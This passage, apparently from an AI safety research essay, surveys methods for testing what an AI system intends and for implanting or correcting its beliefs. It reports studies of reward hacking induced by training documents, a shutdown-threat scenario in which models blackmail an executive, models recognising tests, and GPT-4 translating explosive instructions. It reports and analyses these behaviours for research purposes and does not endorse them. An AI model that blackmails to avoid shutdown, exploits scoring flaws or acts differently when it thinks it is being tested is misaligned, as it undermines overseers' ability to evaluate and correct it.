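| A rewritten report, whoever does the work | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| To do the rewriting itself | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The editor's promise makes the first two assistants stop. By the test, both intended the report to be rewritten, although the first wanted this only because it would satisfy the user. The test therefore identifies means as well as ends. In an example from Ward and colleagues, a robot that fetches coffee also gets the beans, works the espresso machine and resists being switched off. The robot would skip any of these steps if its result were already guaranteed, so it intended each of them.

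Passing the test does not show that an outcome is a terminal goal, but a second guarantee further along the chain can help show whether it is one. In the last column, the user is certain to be satisfied and nobody has promised to rewrite the report. The first assistant stops and the second carries on, so the rewritten report was a means for the first and an end for the second. Strictly, the first assistant's stopping shows only that it values a rewritten report for its own sake at no more than 3, the effort of rewriting it.

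The editor's guarantee makes the assistant's work unnecessary but leaves its belief about the user's wishes unchanged. With a correction, the assistant learns that the work would not have pleased her anyway. If the assistant's goal is purely derived, it should drop the goal in either case.

An agent may also have more reasons than it needs. Alice donates to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction. Suppose these benefits are worth 5, 4 and 3 to her and the donation costs 2, so donating is worth 10. If her friends were going to admire her anyway, keeping the money would be worth only 4, and she would still donate. She would also donate if any two of the benefits were guaranteed, since the best pair is worth 9. She would keep the money only if all three were guaranteed, because keeping it would then be worth 12. A tester who guaranteed one benefit at a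 time would therefore wrongly conclude that she wanted none of them. To avoid this error, Ward and colleagues count an outcome as intended if it belongs to a smallest set of outcomes that would, if guaranteed together, remove the agent's reason to act. Alice also receives the charity's newsletter, but it belongs to no such set, so it does not count as intended.

### Inferring intention from behaviour

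An observer usually cannot see the values that this definition compares. Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version, under which the agent intended an outcome if it behaves differently once the tester has fixed that outcome. This version again uses the smallest set that has this effect.

They prove that the two versions agree if the agent meets two conditions and the observer's picture of causes and effects matches the agent's. First, the agent must choose the best policy under every change that a tester could make to its environment. An assistant that failed to notice the editor's promise would keep rewriting, and the tester would wrongly conclude that it did not intend a rewritten report. Second, the agent must prefer its original policy to the alternative only when the original is strictly better. If rewriting took no effort, the promise would make both options equally good, and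 an assistant that did not meet this condition might keep rewriting.

A thermostat intends a warm room under the behavioural definition, because it turns off the heating when sunlight has already warmed the room. Ward and colleagues accept that the definition covers a broad range of systems, and think the word "intends" is more appropriate the better a system fits the description of a rational agent.

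Ward and colleagues apply their test to agents that other researchers had trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs through a level to collect a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers put it in front of the agent, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. Getting the coin was therefore not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. Agents that had trained with coins in many different places did change course, so they intended to get the coin. A strict test would also try the coin in combination with other outcomes, but Ward and colleagues say that checking every combination is not feasible. Ten candidate outcomes allow 1,023 combinations. The result doesn't show whether the agent that ignored the coin wanted to reach the end of the level or had merely learned to keep moving right.

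Ward and colleagues then tried the test on GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. A user who feared a heart attack asked whether to chew some aspirin. GPT-4 told the user to call the emergency services and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was already on its way, GPT-4 recommended an aspirin unless the user was allergic. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 intended to get the user to seek medical help. If so, the help was presumably a means to the user's survival, but these two answers cannot confirm that.

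In another of their cases, they instructed GPT-4 to make a user say "banana", and it began hinting at a long yellow fruit. It stopped when the user mentioned a banana but continued in a control where the user mentioned an apple, so mentioning any fruit was not enough to change its behaviour. When the instructions added that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", GPT-4 steered the conversation towards "monkey" first and moved on once the user had said it.

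In a third case the test gives an implausible result. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making C-4, an explosive, into English, but refused when the user added "I already know how to make C-4". The added sentence meant that the user would know how to make C-4 with or without the translation. Because GPT-4 changed its behaviour when this outcome was guaranteed, the test, taken literally, implies that it had intended to teach the user to make explosives.

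Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that GPT-4 did not connect the French text with C-4 until the user named it. They compare this to a philosophers' example in which Louis sets out to kill his uncle and, on the way, accidentally runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. Louis did not intend to kill the pedestrian, because he did not know who it was. The other explanation is that GPT-4 understood the text from the start, and the explicit mention of C-4 made it give more weight to being harmless and less to being helpful. If the first explanation is right, mentioning C-4 changed a belief that the tester did not mean to change, whereas on the second it changed something closer to a goal.

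A further prompt in which the user named C-4 but said they did not know how to make it could have shown whether the guarantee mattered. If GPT-4 had refused this too, the name alone would explain the refusal.

### An observer who can redesign the world

Ward and colleagues fix particular outcomes, whereas Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask what an observer could learn by redesigning the agent's whole environment. Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring an agent's reward function from its behaviour. In a single environment, many reward functions fit the same behaviour, which Amin and Singh attribute to two causes.

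The first cause is the choice of units. Doubling every reward, or adding 5 to all of them, doesn't change the agent's behaviour in any environment, so these count as the same reward function written differently. An agent that is indifferent between all states is a special case, because it may behave in any way. The second cause is that two different reward functions may produce the same behaviour in one environment. Suppose an agent always takes the shortest route to a square x and passes a square y on the way. It may care only about x, or it may like y as well. If the observer builds walls that make x distant and leave y close, an agent that likes y enough will go to y instead.

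Amin and Singh prove that an observer who can decide where every action leads can find the reward function, apart from its units, in a small number of experiments. The observer first groups the states into pairs and lets the agent either stay in one state of a pair or move to the other. Many pairs fit into one environment, so each experiment halves the candidates for the best state. The same method finds the worst. For every other state, the agent then chooses between staying there and taking a gamble that leads to the best state with probability q and to the worst otherwise. If the worst state counts as 0 and the best as 1, the reward of a state is the q at which the agent is indifferent. If the agent stays when q is 0.5 and gambles when q is 0.75, the reward is between those values, so the observer tries 0.625 next. With 100 states, seven experiments find the best one, seven find the worst,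 and seven more measure all the rest to within 0.01.

This procedure can isolate terminal goals because the observer controls what each state leads to. If a storeroom doesn't lead to a door, key or exit, only an agent that values being there for its own sake has a reason to stay.

Real experimenters have less power. Amin and Singh simulated one who could only add or remove walls in a ten-by-ten grid, where one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the others nothing. With the best single maze they tried, the estimate of the squares' values was still off by more than 5 on at least one square. They also describe a method that chooses each new maze to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible, and prove that it needs only somewhat more experiments than the best possible method. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) studies the use of several tasks, and points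 out that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' assistance game has the same weakness as earlier work, because the person and the machine share only one task.

Arghal and colleagues say the result assumes that the agent sees its whole environment, maximises its utility perfectly and adapts perfectly to every new environment, and that the observer is free to design these environments. They think language-model agents are unlikely to meet these conditions. In their experiments, the model chose the best available moves less often as grids became larger and had more obstacles. A detour in a difficult maze may therefore reflect the model's difficulty with the maze rather than a goal of reaching something along the way.

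They also made changes that should not matter. They reflected, rotated and transposed the grids, and swapped the start and the goal, and found no significant difference in the model's performance. Such checks are useful in any belief intervention. If a model's behaviour varied with the orientation of the grid, a tester could not safely draw conclusions from its response to a new wall.

Amin and Singh's agent also knows how each new environment works. A tester usually has to tell a language model how the new environment works, and the model may not believe the tester, just as some people did not believe that Julie and Mark had come to no harm.

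### Telling, training and editing

The quickest way to change a model's belief is to tell it something. Slocum and colleagues tested this method by having Claude write 20 persuasive system prompts, the standing instructions that a model reads before a conversation, for each false fact and keeping the one that worked best. The prompted models used the false facts in their work, even in rough estimates that depended on them only indirectly. But they often abandoned the facts when a second model argued against them, or when the researchers asked for an answer based on common sense instead of what they had been taught, so a prompted model may be going along with a claim that it does not accept.

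Training on synthetic documents, the method used to implant the false belief about cakes, produced beliefs that mostly survived the same pressure. Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 documents for each fact, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. In a separate experiment with a reasoning model, longer and more critical thinking hardly weakened the beliefs. Models rarely changed an answer they had settled on early in their reasoning. The method failed only on the most absurd claims, so it should easily implant a belief about what one user wants done with her report.

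Editing a model's internal states gives the tester the most direct control in principle, but it has so far been the least effective method. Slocum and colleagues tried a method that overwrites associations stored in a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. It often changed one consequence of a fact but not the others. In the grid experiments, temporary edits to a model's activity had little effect on its moves. If behaviour stays the same after such an edit, the edit most likely did not change the belief.

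The effects of training on documents last longer than those of a prompt, but training can also change more than the tester intended. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, asked models whether various things were real or fictional. The researchers had invented some of these things, such as a mineral called orrenite. On average, the original model gave the invented things a 0.008 probability of being real. The average was 0.343 for models each trained on documents about a single false fact. Confidence in real things hardly changed. Training a model to believe one false thing may therefore make it readier to believe others.

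Documents may also affect goals. In the cheese experiment of Li and colleagues, documents helped determine which values a model adopted from later training. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on texts that discussed Claude's tendency to exploit flaws in its scoring but never demonstrated it. In this work, which they call preliminary, the texts could make models exploit such flaws more or less often. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* found that training on liberal or conservative conversations had less effect on questions further from politics, but still affected results on a test of gender bias.

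To change the report-writing assistant's belief, a tester could train it on articles stating that this company's staff prefer to keep their own wording. The articles should not describe how a good assistant respects other people's prose, because that might teach the assistant to value restraint for its own sake. The tester should also train a second copy of the model on the same number of similar articles about something irrelevant, to measure the effect of the training itself.

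Training a new model for every belief is slow, so Sutradhar and Roger tried to combine documents with prompting. They trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on documents about thousands of false facts, and put a label before each document that stated its fact. They wanted the model to treat any new fact in the label as its own knowledge. The original model acted on a new fact without mentioning where it had read it 9 per cent of the time, which rose to 65 per cent after training on 100 facts and 86 per cent after 10,000. However, when questions assumed the truth, models trained on documents about the particular false fact held to it more firmly.

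### Checking that the belief has changed

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) shows why asking a model what it believes gives only weak evidence. Suppose developers train a model to judge whether computer code is correct, and an engineer marks its answers. The model may learn to report what it believes about the code, or to predict what the engineer would say. If the engineer never makes a mistake during training, both methods earn full marks, but they give different answers later, on code with a fault too subtle for the engineer to notice. If the engineer makes mistakes that follow a learnable pattern, only predicting the engineer earns full marks.

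Friedl and colleagues prove that, even with error-free feedback, no training method can guarantee an honest model if it relies only on feedback about behaviour and has no other way to favour one equally capable model over another. The theorem does not estimate how often training goes wrong, and it does not rule out methods that look inside the model. Smolin and Wilder found that strong models' stated probabilities predict their decisions. Still, once a user has written that she only wants her typing errors fixed, any competent assistant can work out which answer would earn credit. Saying that she wants the errors fixed would therefore not show that this belief guides what the assistant does with the file.

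A tester can learn more from tasks that depend on the belief without mentioning it, such as the oven program in the cake experiment. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* argues that language models have belief-like tendencies rather than beliefs that are simple to check, and that measuring these tendencies is the main problem for this research. On that view, the tester should choose tasks close to the behaviour being studied, because a model may hold a belief in one setting and not in another.

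Another check is to challenge the model, as Sutradhar and Roger did by having a user reject each false fact twice, the second time citing authoritative sources. The original model still held to the fact at the end of 0.6 per cent of conversations, and the model with the labelled training did so in 47 per cent. Further training, which rewarded the model for using a fact without mentioning the label, raised this to 55 per cent. But the researchers acknowledge that this reward could have taught the model to hide its source without believing the fact any more firmly.

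They therefore examined the models with a Jacobian lens, which translates activity partway through a model into the words that activity makes more likely later on. They counted words such as "false" and "wrong" among the ten most prominent words right after the model finished reading the label. In the original model, the average count was 0.534 for false facts and 0.007 for true ones. After the labelled training, it was 0.013 for false facts and 0.010 for true ones, so the lens no longer showed any sign of disbelief.

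That is better evidence than the model's own answers, but the lens results did not fully match the results of the challenges. After the further training, the model was more likely to give up facts for which the lens had shown more of these words, but there was no such relationship before the training. The lens may miss a form of doubt that does not involve these words.

### The same threat, described as real

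Sutradhar and Roger also tested whether changing a model's belief changes its behaviour. They used the blackmail scenario of Lynch and colleagues, but tried to set the model's belief instead of sorting the runs by what the model said. They kept the inbox, the threat of shutdown and the executive's affair the same, and varied only a statement about whether the company and its mail system were real. They tested a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, after both stages of their training.

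| Where the statement appeared | Runs with blackmail (of 120) | Per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 13 | 11 |
| In the label for facts | 8 | 7 |
| In the system prompt | 13 | 11 |
| In the user's message | 20 | 17 |

With 120 runs, each percentage has a standard error of two to three points, and Sutradhar and Roger conclude that the statement did not clearly change the model's behaviour. The model blackmailed less often with the statement in one position and more often with it in another, so a tester who tried only one position might have reported that the statement reduced blackmail or that it increased it.

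This result does not show that the model behaves the same whether or not it thinks it is in a test. Without any statement, the model called the scenario a test in only 5 of 120 runs, so it may already have believed the situation was real. If so, there was almost no belief for the statement to change.

The training that prepared the model to accept new facts was also a problem, because it changed the model's behaviour much more than any of the facts did. Qwen3.6-27B blackmailed the executive in 121 of 240 runs before the training and in 33 of 240 after it. Nobody knows whether the original model would have responded to the statement in the same way. Sutradhar and Roger add that, for facts about a model's own situation, even a clear change in behaviour could not have shown whether the model believed what it had read or was going along with it.

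### What each result permits

Suppose a tester corrects the report-rewriting assistant's belief about what the user wants. The assistant either keeps rewriting or stops, and each result has several explanations.

| What the assistant does | Possible explanation | Further result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps rewriting | It does not believe the correction | It also predicts her wishes wrongly in other tasks |
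| Keeps rewriting | It believes the correction, but the change was too small to matter | It stops when the evidence is stronger or the rewrite takes more effort |
| Keeps rewriting | It has a second reason | It stops when the tester removes that reason too |
| Keeps rewriting | It has a habit | It rewrites mainly in familiar settings, and stops after enough bad results |
| Keeps rewriting | Rewriting is a terminal goal | It finds new ways to rewrite and accepts losses to do so, with no other reason left |
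| Stops | Rewriting was a derived goal | It stops however it learns the fact, and starts again if the fact changes back |
| Stops | It treats the correction as an instruction | It also stops when a similar message is plainly wrong about what she wants |
| Stops | The wording changed something else | It also stops after a message that uses the same words but corrects nothing |

More than one explanation can be true at once. Habit may explain some of the rewriting and disbelief the rest. Obedience may also be a derived goal, resting on the belief that whoever wrote the message is entitled to give orders. In that case stopping does reveal a derived goal, but one that rests on a belief about the writer's authority, not about the user's taste in prose.

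A short protocol for the assistant could look like this:

1. **Choose a suitable task.** The rewrite should take enough effort that the assistant would not do it for a trivial reason, and the assistant should rewrite in most trials but not all. Run each version of the test in many fresh conversations.
2. **Correct the belief without giving an order.** Let the assistant find a message in which the user tells a colleague that she likes her wording and is only worried about typing errors. As a control, use a message of the same length that says this about a different report.
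3. **Check the belief separately.** In copies of the same conversations, ask the assistant to bet points on whether she will accept a rewritten version. Use copies because the question itself might make the assistant think about her wishes before it acts.
4. **Reverse the correction.** In other conversations, start with evidence that she wants only the errors fixed, and then add a message in which she asks a colleague for help with a complete rewrite. An assistant that wants to please her should now begin rewriting.
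5. **If it keeps rewriting, test the other reasons.** Tell it that the company has no house style. Promise that a human editor will rewrite the report anyway. Let it see her reactions to several unwanted rewrites. Then take away its usual editing tool but leave a less familiar one, which an assistant with a mere habit would be less likely to use.
6. **If it stops, test for obedience.** Add a line to the file that says "do not rewrite", and make clear from the messages that the line is left over from an old template and that she does want a rewrite. An assistant that cares about her wishes should ignore the line.

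Suppose the model rewrites 90 of 100 reports at first, 84 after the control message and 15 after the correction. Of the 75-point drop, the control message accounts for 6 points and the content of the correction for the other 69. If the model bets correctly in only 80 of 100 copies in step 3, disbelief in the correction could explain all 15 remaining rewrites, and the tester would have no reason yet to suspect a terminal goal. If it bets correctly in 99, disbelief could explain only about one of them, and step 5 is worth running.

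The protocol tests one link in the chain. An assistant that passes every step may want to satisfy the user for her own sake or in order to stay in service. To find out which, the tester would have to repeat the procedure with the belief that satisfying her helps the assistant stay in service, for example by letting it learn that her opinion has no influence on whether the company keeps it. The tester can check only for further goals that they think of.
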